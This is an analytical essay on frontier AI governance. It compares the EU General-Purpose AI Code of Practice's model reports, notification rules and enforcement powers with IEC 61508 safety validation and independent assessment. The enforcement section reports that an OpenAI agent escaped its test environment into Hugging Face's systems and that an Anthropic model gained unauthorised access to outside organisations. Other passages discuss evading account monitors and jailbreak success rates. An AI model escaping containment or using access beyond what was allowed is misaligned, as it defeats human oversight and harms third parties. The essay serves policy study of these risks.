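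The rule can reasonably be read as applying throughout development and internal use. On this reading, a company that finds a risk unacceptable, or can foresee that it soon will, must deal with the risk before continuing. This could halt a training run, so release is not the only point at which the Code binds a company.

The condition still falls short of a gate, because a training run under the Code continues until somebody finds a problem. How soon that happens depends on the trigger points and light evaluations, which the company designs. By contrast, a company that relies on the Code cannot lawfully place a model on the market until it has completed the assessment and found the risks acceptable.

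The Code therefore supports claim (b), that companies gather their safety evidence for the release, much better than claim (a), that nothing but the release decision binds them. People also disagree about whether the AI Act itself covers models that a company uses only internally. If it does not, a signatory's promises about internal use go beyond what the Act requires.

### What goes into a Model Report

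The Model Report is the document in which a signatory explains to the AI Office why it went ahead. Its core, in Measure 7.2 of the Code, has three elements:

- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins;
- the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold;
- an account of how the company made the decision, including any part that governments or outside evaluators played in it.

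In the example above, the justification would be that the model had reached the cyber tier but its safeguards cut successful attacks to 2%. That justification would no longer hold if, for example, someone published a reliable way to evade the account monitor, or the company gave ordinary users the tools it had reserved for security firms. A list of such conditions is valuable because the company writes it before it has a failure to excuse. If one of the conditions is met, the company has to update the report.

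Most of the rest of the Model Report is evidence. The company describes the model, how it has used the model and expects others to use it, the versions it will offer, and the principles the model should follow. It provides all test results relevant to the systemic risks and explains how it ran and scored each test. It also compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have brought out the model's full abilities.

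For each relevant evaluation, the company includes at least five randomly chosen samples of test inputs and model outputs. The AI Office can ask for many more. Officials can use the samples to check how the company interpreted its scores, for example whether a low score on a dangerous task means the model failed or refused to attempt it.

The report also covers the limits of each safeguard, the company's security measures and any available reports from outside evaluators. The company must also describe how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models to do so, and what new safeguards it plans. It also tells the AI Office about developments that could change the risks more widely, such as a training technique that makes models much cheaper to build or a model whose written reasoning is harder for people to follow.

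A Model Report resembles a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In both, a company claims that the risk is acceptable and supports the claim with evidence. The report also lists the conditions under which its justification would fail, and a good safety case exposes weaknesses of this kind. But the company does not have to link each step of its reasoning to a particular piece of evidence, so a long report could include all the required contents and still have an argument that is hard to follow. A general-purpose model also has no single stated use, so the company has to describe its assumptions about how people will use the model, and those assumptions may be wrong.

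A public system card, like the one for Astra, can contain many of the same results as a Model Report, but the developer decides what to include. The AI Office receives the Model Report in full, except where a national security law requires the company to remove something. The public may see much less, because under Measure 10.2 a signatory publishes a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may remove commercial secrets and details that would weaken its safeguards.

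| | Model Report | Public system card | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reader | The AI Office | The public | Whoever must judge the system's safety |
| Contents | A list in the Code | The developer's choice | An argument that links claims to evidence |
| Effect on a release | The company must send the report but needs no approval | None, unless another rule gives it one | Depends on the industry; a regulator may have to consent first |

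### Notification and approval

A company must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. Under Measure 7.7 of the Code, it may send the full report up to 15 working days later if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, but must in that case send an interim report without delay. The interim report contains the justification, the conditions under which that justification would fail, the account of the decision and the information about wider changes in risk. It does not have to contain the test results, so people may be using the model for up to about three weeks before the AI Office receives them.

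The Code requires notification rather than approval. Unlike a nuclear operator at one of ONR's hold points, a signatory can send its report and release the model on the same day, without waiting for an answer. The Code's glossary defines a "confirmed" framework or report as one approved under the company's own procedures.

The arrangement has some advantages. A small regulator does not hold up every launch, and a company cannot shift responsibility for a bad decision onto officials, because they did not approve it. But a report that arrives on the day of release can influence the release only because the company expects a regulator to read it, and the strength of that influence depends on what the regulator can do afterwards.

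### The exemption for similar models

The Code requires less checking for models that are "similarly safe or safer" compared with a safe reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code was published on July 10, 2025, or a company must have put it through the full assessment, found its risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a report. The company making the comparison must also know the reference model well and have no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

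The new model then has to meet three conditions. The company must foresee no materially different way for the model to cause the harm in question. The model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The company must also know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. The company makes this comparison separately for each risk, so a model might meet the conditions for biological weapons risk but not for cyberattack risk.

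For a risk on which the model qualifies, the company does not need outside evaluators before release or for monitoring afterwards. If the model qualifies on every risk, the company can also skip the regular six-monthly update of its Model Report. It still has to send a Model Report explaining why the exemption applies. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

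The exemption makes sense for a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model, and a model that clearly advances the frontier should not qualify. The exemption's weak point is that models released before July 2025 can serve as references, although nobody had to put them through the Code's assessment. Quick benchmarks could also miss a dangerous skill that the new model has and the reference model lacks, which is presumably why the company must allow a wide margin for uncertainty.

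### What signing means

Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 55 of the AI Act requires all providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing gives a company less paperwork and more legal certainty than proving compliance in another way. Signatories are presumed to comply, but the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

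The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter matters only to the few providers with the most advanced models, so most of the 21 are unlikely to use it. The Commission's list does not include Meta or DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which are among China's leading developers. If these companies offer models this advanced in the EU, they have to satisfy the Commission by other means.

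### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Code had no enforcement behind it in its first year. Now the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can demand documents under Article 91, evaluate a model under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93, as Martino Lena sets out. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

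The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first tool of choice and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can request safeguards if an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. The article also allows it to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

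The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which took effect on August 10, lets officials evaluating a model require every level of access that the provider's own employees have. This can include the source code, the model's parameters and the computers on which it runs. Officials can also make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what they tested. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it considers whether they have had a contract with the provider or a competing provider in the previous twelve months.

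The same regulation contains the closest thing in these rules to an outside veto. In urgent cases that risk serious harm, the European Commission can order interim measures even before it opens formal proceedings. The regulation's example is an order that prevents a company from making a model available on the market. This power could stop a release, but it is not a gate, because the company may proceed unless the Commission acts. Before acting, the Commission needs a preliminary finding that the company has broken the law. It must also learn of the danger in time. The Model Report may arrive only on the day of release, so a warning would have to come from the earlier dialogues, the company's framework, public announcements or an insider. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for insiders, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency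 requirements* (2026).

Staff numbers limit how closely the Commission can examine what it receives. In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). A panel of 60 independent scientists advises them.

### Late access to Anthropic's strongest model

The EU's difficulty in getting access to Anthropic's Mythos model shows how far a regulator's knowledge of a model can lag behind its use. According to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos could outperform people at finding and exploiting security flaws. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, asking for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to get access. A parliamentary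 committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined because of the short notice.

At the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, its programme for letting selected organisations test Mythos before a wider release, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). ENISA did not get access until September. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (September 10, 2026) counts the delay from June, when Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners. When ENISA gained access, Anthropic already had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not receive, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

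Anthropic may not have been responsible for the whole delay. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quotes a source on the need to agree terms and set up secure arrangements before ENISA could use the model. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* adds that in June, shortly after the agreement with the EU, the US Department of Commerce sent Anthropic an export-control directive, which may have complicated matters. OpenAI was much quicker, and ENISA could test Astra within about a week of its release.

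The episode is weak evidence about the Commission's formal powers, because ENISA's access came from a voluntary agreement. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that in May, before Anthropic made its offer, a Commission spokesman said the AI Office would ensure access, if needed, once its powers began in August. According to The Next Web, the Commission has not disclosed whether this pressure led to the agreement. The Code would not have helped ENISA get access, because it entitles the AI Office to a report about a model but not to the model itself.

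The affair illustrates the difference between notification and approval. If Anthropic had needed the EU's consent to release Mythos 5 to its partners, it would have had a strong reason to settle the terms of access quickly. Instead, the partners used the model for three months while the negotiations went on. In September it was still unclear which configuration ENISA was testing or what would happen if it found a serious problem.

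### The first enforcement steps

The Commission first used its new powers in response to models escaping from tests. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Virkkunen said in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the world's most advanced models. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

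As of December 6, the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission might open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can act on incidents that happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission takes that view, its first formal case against a frontier developer will concern how the company contained a model during testing rather than a decision to release one.

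## Overall safety validation in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 spreads its safety checks over the whole life of a system. Part of the reason is that in the 1980s industry gained programmable controllers that could replace simple electrical relays. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, recalls that many engineers doubted whether software was fit for safety work. Software was harder to follow than wiring and easier to change, and a fault could stay hidden until unusual conditions triggered it. A test of the finished product can easily miss such a fault, so it helps that the standard also governs how people specify, design, install and maintain safety systems.

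Overall safety validation is the thirteenth of the standard's sixteen phases. Engineers carry it out on the installed safety systems. It is the phase that most resembles an AI developer's release decision.

### The sixteen phases

The standard starts from equipment that could hurt people, such as a chemical tank, and the control system that runs it. The early phases determine what separate protection the equipment needs, and the later ones cover building, checking and maintaining that protection. Fowler's *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* (2022) explains what the first five phases produce, and IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) sets out the full sequence.

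| Phase | What it hands on |
|---|---|
| 1. Concept | Knowledge of the equipment, its control system and its surroundings, for phase 2 |
| 2. Overall scope definition | The boundaries of the hazard analysis, for phase 3 |
| 3. Hazard and risk analysis | The hazardous events, their causes, and their risks or consequences, for phase 4 |
| 4. Overall safety requirements | A safety function for each hazardous event and the risk reduction it must achieve, for phase 5 |
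| 5. Overall safety requirements allocation | A share of the requirements for each protective system, with a safety integrity level for each electronic safety function, for phases 6 to 11 |
| 6. Overall operation and maintenance planning | A plan for phase 14 |
| 7. Overall safety validation planning | A plan for phase 13 |
| 8. Overall installation and commissioning planning | A plan for phase 12 |
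| 9. System safety requirements specification | Detailed requirements for the designers in phase 10 |
| 10. Realisation of the electronic safety systems | Finished hardware and software, for phase 12 |
| 11. Other risk reduction measures | Finished protection of other kinds, such as relief valves and barriers, for phase 12 |
| 12. Overall installation and commissioning | Working systems on site, for phase 13 |
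| 13. Overall safety validation | Evidence that the installed systems meet the requirements from phase 4, for phase 14 |
| 14. Overall operation, maintenance and repair | Records of tests and failures, which may lead to phase 15 |
| 15. Overall modification and retrofit | A change, which sends the team back to the earliest phase it affects |
| 16. Decommissioning or disposal | Nothing further, because the equipment leaves service |

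The phases overlap in practice. Some teams can write the three plans while others design the systems, and teams may go back and forth between setting the scope and analysing the hazards. The plant owner is responsible for every phase but, according to Lundteigen, often hires an engineering company for the first twelve. Operation and modification can then last 10 to 30 years.

A validation plan normally specifies who will run the tests, under which operating conditions, and what counts as a pass. The team writes the plan before the system exists, so validation has one of the four parts of a gate, criteria set before there are any results.

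IEC 61508 cannot by itself keep a plant shut after a failed validation, because IEC's publications are only recommendations. Laws, regulators and contracts can make them binding. Lundteigen notes that in many industries, a company that cannot show its systems are safe may lose access to the market or have to stop operating.

The 2010 text remains in force until the third edition appears. The 61508 Association, an industry group whose members help revise such standards, expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The draft that national committees voted on in 2025, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps overall safety validation and adds rules on how independent the people doing it must be. It also notes that a company can use a safety case to show that it conforms to the standard. The final text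 may differ, but neither change would alter the place of validation in the lifecycle.

### Safety integrity levels

A safety function is a single protective action, such as closing a valve when the pressure is too high. Its safety integrity level (SIL) is a rating of how dependable the action must be. For a function needed no more than about once a year, the target is an average probability of failure on demand, meaning the chance that it fails when needed. For a function in more frequent or continuous use, the target is a rate of dangerous failures per hour.

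| SIL | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |

A higher safety integrity level also brings stricter rules on hardware design, programming methods, tools and procedures. These rules exist because statistics predict failures from worn-out parts much better than failures from programming mistakes. IEC acknowledges that the probability of the second kind, which it calls systematic failures, generally can't be quantified. It still lets a company claim that a function achieves its target if the company has met all the standard's requirements, so the claimed figure rests partly on trust in a disciplined process.

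### A pressure shutdown system from hazard to design

Lundteigen works through the example of a tank that separates gas from liquid. If a valve on the outlet closes when it shouldn't, pressure builds up and the tank could burst. Suppose this happens once a year and the owner will tolerate at most one burst in 1,000 years. The protection must then make bursts 1,000 times less frequent than these valve closures.

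A mechanical relief valve reduces the risk by a factor of 10, because it fails at most once in every 10 times it is needed. The remaining factor of 100 must come from an electronic shutdown system, in which a sensor detects high pressure and a controller closes the inlet. This system may therefore fail at most once in every 100 times it is needed, a probability of 0.01. That is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and Lundteigen chooses SIL 2, the stricter level. Multiplying the two factors is valid only if the protections fail independently. If one blocked pipe could disable both, the owner would have far less protection than calculated.

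The following details are invented to continue the example. The specification requires the system to close the inlet within 10 seconds of the pressure reaching 12 bar, with an average probability of failure on demand between 0.001 and 0.01. Together, the sensor, controller and inlet valve suffer two hidden dangerous failures per million hours. Staff test the system once a year, or every 8,760 hours. A hidden failure is about equally likely to begin at any time between two tests, so on average it lasts for half the interval before somebody finds it. The average probability of failure on demand is approximately:

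0.000002 × 8,760 ÷ 2 = 0.0088

This narrowly meets the SIL 2 target. With one demand a year and a relief valve that fails one time in 10, the expected frequency of a burst is 1 × 0.0088 × 0.1 per year, or about once in 1,140 years, which is within the owner's limit of once in 1,000 years.

### Verification, validation and assessment

Three kinds of check apply to this system, and the ten-second requirement shows how they differ. *Verification* happens throughout the lifecycle and checks the output of each phase against that phase's requirements. An engineer might read the controller's program to confirm that it closes the valve at 12 bar, or repeat the reliability calculation. The program and the calculation could both be correct even if the installed valve sticks.

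*Validation* checks the installed system. After phase 12, the team applies 12 bar of pressure to the sensor and times the valve. The team must also consider the shutdown system and the relief valve together, since the owner relies on both. Lundteigen describes the aim as confirming at the facility, after extensive tests before start-up, that the systems together can manage safety.

In a *functional safety assessment*, people independent of the work judge whether the whole effort has achieved functional safety. An assessor might ask why the team believed the outlet valve would close by mistake only once a year. If it actually does so five times a year, the tank is in danger even though the shutdown system passes every test against its specification.

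Tests on site can measure the closing time directly, but they are a poor way to show that the system meets its SIL target. To be 95% confident that the probability of failure is below 0.01, the team would need about 300 consecutive successes, and 300 tests in one week would still reveal little about faults that develop over months of disuse. The team therefore relies on the reliability calculation, the failure data behind it, and records showing that the designers followed the rules for SIL 2. Final validation depends heavily on this evidence from earlier phases, and a longer final test could not make up for neglecting them.

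### What happens after a failed validation

IEC requires a company that wants to conform to the standard to demonstrate that it has satisfied all the relevant requirements. Suppose the inlet valve takes 15 seconds to close. The team cannot truthfully record a pass, and it has to find out where the fault entered:

- If an installer fitted an air line that is too narrow, the team goes back to phase 12, replaces the line and repeats the test.
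- If the designers chose a mechanism too weak to move the valve quickly, the work returns to phase 10. The new design then needs verification, installation and validation.
- If the investigation also reveals that pressure in the tank rises faster than anyone assumed, even 10 seconds may be too long. The team must go back to the hazard analysis in phase 3 and revise everything that depended on it.

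In the second case, the engineers might add a part that releases air from the mechanism faster, so that the valve closes in 7 seconds. But the new part can also fail, which raises the rate of hidden failures from 2 to 2.4 per million hours. With yearly tests, the average probability of failure on demand is now 0.0105, just outside SIL 2, and the engineers would miss this if they looked only at the failed test. They could test the system every six months instead, which would lower the probability to 0.0053, but they would then have to change the maintenance plan from phase 6.

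The team could also accept 15 seconds, but only if it reopened the hazard analysis and showed that the tank can withstand the extra pressure. The people running the validation test cannot accept the slower valve just so the plant can open on Monday as planned.

### How a release decision compares

A release decision resembles validation in that the developer adds safeguards to a nearly finished model and tests the combination before outsiders depend on it. A bad result should also send staff back to earlier work, as it does under the EU Code. The resemblance is weaker when each part of the shutdown example has to be matched to part of a release decision.

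The best counterpart to the *safety function* is a safeguard around the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers or a monitor that suspends an account. The model itself corresponds to the tank, since it is the source of the danger. Its trained habit of refusing harmful requests is harder to place, but it belongs to the model as the everyday control system belongs to the tank, and safety engineers rely on such systems only to a limited extent. According to Lundteigen, a widely used method for setting SILs credits the everyday control system with at most a tenfold reduction in risk. Fowler explains that a company claiming fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours for that system must treat it as a safety system and apply the full standard. By the same reasoning, a developer should not rely heavily on refusals unless it has specified and tested them as strictly as any separate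 safeguard.

A developer's capability thresholds or risk tiers serve as its *requirements specification*, but they mainly describe when a model becomes dangerous, which is closer to a hazard analysis. Requirements for the safeguards tend to be much vaguer. OpenAI requires that Astra's safeguards robustly prevent serious attacks, but a tester cannot derive a pass mark from that as an engineer can from "within 10 seconds". Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, regard setting detailed requirements as one of the biggest difficulties for AI safety cases. Companies in other industries can derive them from established regulations and standards, which frontier AI does not yet have.

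Developers publish many percentages that resemble a *failure target*, but these can't be compared directly with the targets in IEC 61508, because an attacker, unlike a pressure surge, can reword a refused prompt and try again. Astra, for example, refused 91.5% of trick prompts about cyberattacks, and its 8.5% failure rate falls within SIL 1. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a monitor might stop the attacker early, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

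The tank also needs its shutdown system about once a year, whereas a popular model may receive dangerous requests every hour. IEC 61508 would therefore use the hourly scale, on which even SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in about 11 years. Many failed refusals do no harm, because the user is only curious or cannot carry out the plan. To set a comparable target, a developer would need to know how often a failure leads to harm, and it has little data to estimate this.

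The *installed context* of the shutdown system is one tank with its own pipes and operators, but a model has many contexts. The developer can test its own application with every safeguard switched on, but other companies will connect the model to tools and data that the developer has never seen. If the developer publishes the parameters, users can remove the safeguards. Like a test on one tank, a test of a model is valid only for the configuration tested. Astra's success rate on demonstration attacks, for instance, depended heavily on the user's level of access.

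Validation checks a system against a specification that should already be complete, whereas tests before an AI model's release are also used to discover what the dangers are. When OpenAI discovered late that Astra might be a Critical model, it was doing what IEC 61508 calls hazard analysis, which belongs to phase 3, on a product it had largely built.

A release decision also settles whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In the tank example, the owner chose the limit of one burst in 1,000 years before anyone designed the shutdown system, and validation could not change it. OpenAI's CEO, by contrast, can judge the safeguards and accept the remaining risk in the same decision. The EU Code narrows this difference by requiring companies to set their acceptance criteria beforehand.

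A release decision therefore combines work that IEC 61508 assigns to phases 3, 4 and 13, sometimes within a few weeks. This helps explain why developers gather so much evidence for it. Combining the phases is also a weakness, because developers who find a hazard just before launch have little time to change the design, and adding another safeguard or restricting access is much quicker than retraining the model.

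### The argument for assurance throughout a model's life

Feakins and colleagues object to this focus on the end of development. In established industries, engineers begin a safety case when development starts and maintain it until the system leaves service. AI researchers have used the term since 2024, but Feakins and colleagues think they have mostly applied it to arguments that a finished model is safe to release. Some of this research mentions training or later monitoring, usually in little detail.

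Researchers justify safety cases for AI by pointing to their long use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Part of the objection is that this record is no reason to trust an AI version that omits the methods those industries relied on. Feakins and colleagues give the example of aircraft engines. Manufacturers test how an engine copes with a bird strike, but the test is only one step in the safety argument, because the engine's safety comes from design decisions made throughout its development. Feakins and colleagues consider the typical argument for releasing an AI model much thinner, because it amounts to saying that the developer looked for problems at the end and did not find any.

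Their example of biological and other mass-casualty weapons shows what a fuller argument would include. A developer would first ask whether it could eliminate the hazard by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. Because the data are too vast to clean completely, it would then train the model to refuse harmful requests and add further protections for when refusals fail. At each step it would record the remaining risk and who had accepted it. The resulting safety case has separate branches for development, deployment and post-release, each with its own evidence. In IEC 61508, each phase similarly builds on the results of the previous one.

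Feakins and colleagues also suggest that the levels in AI safety frameworks are a possible counterpart to SILs, and that they would be more useful if backed by industry standards. The comparison is inexact because a SIL specifies how dependable a protection must be, whereas a capability threshold is based on how dangerous the model is. The AI Safety Levels in Anthropic's earlier policy were a closer match, since they set standards for safeguards, but they did not specify failure rates.

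The paper's main argument convincingly describes how safety engineering differs from current AI practice, but it is less convincing as evidence that the change would make models safer. The paper compares two bodies of literature and sketches an example without applying the method to a real model or measuring any result. The engine comparison also depends on developers knowing which early decisions lead to safe behaviour. An engine maker can calculate how a thicker blade will respond to a bird strike, while an AI developer often cannot predict what a change to the training data will do. Records from training may therefore be weaker evidence than records from engine design. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly on systems this uncertain.

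Defenders of testing at release can reply that a general-purpose model has no fixed function to specify. Engineers know what a separator tank is for and can list the ways it might burst. A developer trains one model for programming, medical questions, fiction and uses nobody has thought of yet, and discovers some of the model's abilities only after training. On this view, a specification written at the start would be mostly guesswork, and nobody can usefully assess a model until it is finished.

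This reply is right about completeness, but IEC 61508 requires engineers to specify the protection needed against each hazardous event, and they can do so precisely even if the equipment has countless uses. Fowler applies the method to pedestrians crossing a busy road, treating the flow of traffic as the equipment. The hazard is that people and moving vehicles will occupy the same stretch of road at the same time. The requirement is therefore to keep them apart in time or space, which a crossing, a footbridge or a bypass could achieve. Engineers can write this requirement without specifying where the drivers are going. A developer could likewise require, before training begins, that its safeguards stop users from obtaining a working attack on a power grid, whatever else people do with the model.

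The lack of a fixed function is a more serious problem for the hazard analysis. Traffic engineers know what a collision is, but an AI developer may not know every kind of harm its next model could cause. It can specify protection only against the dangers it has identified, and must revise that list as training and testing reveal more. This is a good reason to keep thorough tests before release, but it doesn't justify waiting until then to start, because several of the main dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, have been on developers' lists for years.

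The 2025 draft of the third edition of IEC 61508 draws a similar boundary. It divides AI software into three classes, roughly according to how far engineers can apply known safety methods to it. The draft covers the first class, but it covers the second only with additional requirements from another specification. For the third and most difficult class, it says only that SILs can apply to the hardware that runs the software.

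## Independent functional safety assessment and external review of AI models

Validation compares an installed safety system with its specification, so a mistake in the specification can go undetected in every test. The people who wrote the specification are also badly placed to notice the mistake. Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1, the general requirements part of the standard, therefore requires a functional safety assessment by competent people who are independent of the work. Several kinds of outside scrutiny of AI companies overlap with such an assessment. One of the most thorough examples, the evaluation group METR's work inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, was not part of any decision to release a model.

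### What assessors examine and recommend

Omron's *What Is Functional Safety Assessment?* reproduces the IEC's short explanation of what assessors do. They consider the activities and outputs of each phase of every lifecycle and judge how far the company has met the standard's objectives and requirements. The overall lifecycle has sixteen phases, and hardware and software have their own lifecycles within it. The company must give the assessors access to everyone involved and to all relevant records and equipment.

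The automation company Yokogawa sells functional safety assessments to plant owners. According to its *Functional Safety Assessments*, an assessor checks at least that staff have carried out every verification, everyone involved was competent, the safety system meets its requirements, no safety problem remains open, and the documents are complete and current.

Much of this is paperwork, but it can uncover real faults. In the tank example, the faster valve stays within SIL 2 only if staff test the system every six months instead of every year. An assessor would look for the calculation behind this and check that the maintenance plan contains the shorter interval. If nobody had told the maintenance staff, the valve would still pass its closing test, but the tank would have less protection than its owner believed.

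The assessors finish by recommending acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. For the tank, they might recommend accepting the system on condition that the owner corrects the maintenance plan before start-up. They might recommend rejecting it if nobody could justify the assumption that the outlet valve closes by mistake only once a year.

These are recommendations. Like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the assessors do not make the final decision, which here is whether the plant starts. But a company that started its plant despite a rejection would find it hard to claim that it had met the standard, and a regulator, insurer or customer who relied on that claim could ask why it had gone ahead.

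IEC 61508-1 calls for several functional safety assessments, which become more thorough as the design matures. Many engineers instead treat the assessment as a final audit, according to Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026), written by a consultant who trains them.

### A deadline set by the hazard

A company may assess after each phase or after several phases together, as long as one assessment takes place before the identified hazards are present (Yokogawa quotes the rule as "before the hazards are introduced"). For the tank, this means before gas first enters under pressure, even if the owner has sold nothing by then or calls the first run a trial.

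The EU Code ties its full assessment to placing a model on the market. The risk of misuse by the public begins at about the same time, because most people cannot misuse a model until they have access to it. Theft could allow misuse earlier, since a thief could copy the parameters as soon as they exist.

The deadlines can be months apart for dangers that come from the model's own actions. A model that might sabotage research or break into other computers is a hazard once its developer gives it tools and a network connection. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. No assessment timed to a product launch could have prevented this. A rule like IEC's would have required an independent assessor to examine the test environment before the agents started work in it.

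Such a deadline would give a model a separate assessment date for each hazard. It would work only if somebody recognised the hazard in time. Plant engineers know when gas will enter a tank, but an AI developer may discover a dangerous ability only by running the test that exposes it. The developer would therefore have to rely on forecasts, which the Code already requires of its signatories. An assessor could check whether the test environment would contain a model somewhat stronger than the forecast. This check would provide weaker evidence than tests of the finished model, but it could be done before anyone is in danger.

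### How independent the assessor must be

IEC 61508 has three grades of independence. An independent person takes no part in the work under assessment and has no direct responsibility for it. An independent department is separate from the departments that do the work. An independent organisation is separate in its management and other resources, so it is normally another company or a public body.

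Two tables set the minimum grade. The first bases it on the worst consequence of a failure. According to its title in IEC's text, this table applies to phases 1 to 8 and 12 to 16, which include the hazard analysis, validation, operation and later changes.

| Consequence | Minimum grade of assessor |
|---|---|
| Minor injury, such as a temporary loss of function | Independent person |
| Serious permanent injury to one or more people, or one death | Independent person, or independent department in harder cases |
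| Several deaths | Independent department, or independent organisation in harder cases |
| Very many deaths | Independent organisation |

The second table covers the detailed specification and design of the electronic safety systems and their software, and goes by safety integrity level.

| Safety integrity level | Minimum grade of assessor |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Independent person |
| SIL 2 | Independent person, or independent department in harder cases |
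| SIL 3 | Independent department, or independent organisation in harder cases |
| SIL 4 | Independent organisation |

A case is harder if the company has little experience with similar designs, if the system is more complex, or if the design or technology is more novel.

OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes the death of thousands of people, which belongs in the bottom row of the first table, so only an independent organisation could assess the hazard analysis, the validation and any later changes. Probability does not affect the grade, so a developer could not choose a lower one by arguing that such a disaster was very unlikely. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would not qualify, because its members are OpenAI leaders, and neither would the Anthropic staff who criticise their company's Risk Reports. Even if the worst case were only several deaths, the novelty and complexity of a frontier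 model would be reasons to use an outside organisation.

The grade for the safeguards is harder to determine because developers do not assign SILs to them. If a company claimed SIL 2 for a filter that blocks dangerous answers, one of its own departments could assess the filter's design. An outside organisation would still have to assess the company's reasons for thinking SIL 2 was enough.

Intertek explains that the higher grades are meant to protect against confirmation bias as well as technical errors. Companies often discover that their arrangements do not suit a higher SIL only when the assessors already belong to the project team and the reporting lines are hard to change.

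### The five stages in the process industry

IEC 61511 adapts the general standard to chemical plants, refineries and similar sites. It names five points in the lifecycle for an assessment:

1. after the team has analysed the hazards and written the safety requirements;
2. after it has designed the safety system;
3. after it has installed and validated the system and written the operating and maintenance procedures;
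4. after the plant has gained some experience of operation and maintenance;
5. after a modification, and before decommissioning.

The stage 3 assessment must take place before start-up, as Yokogawa explains. The current edition, from 2016, also requires periodic assessments during operation.

At Stage 4, assessors compare the original assumptions with what has happened since. From the first year's records, they could learn how often the tank's outlet valve closes by mistake, which no test before start-up could show. An AI developer could similarly compare its red team's methods with the attacks users later attempted. For an AI model, Stage 1 would come before training, when an outside assessor could object that the planned safeguards did not cover a danger and the developer could still change the training data.

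### Outside evaluators under the Code

Appendix 3.5 of the EU Code requires a signatory to have independent external evaluators test its model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk, experience testing models and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect commercial secrets. The signatory must give them enough access, information and time.

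A company may go ahead without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is similarly safe to a reference model. The second is when it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. In that second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. IEC 61508 has no similar exception for a plant owner who cannot find an assessor.

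The Code also provides for outside testing after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, to the model's written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. Under the disclosure procedure that Samwald and colleagues set out, the company normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 working days. This gives evaluators a firmer right to publish than some reviewers of Anthropic's reports have had.

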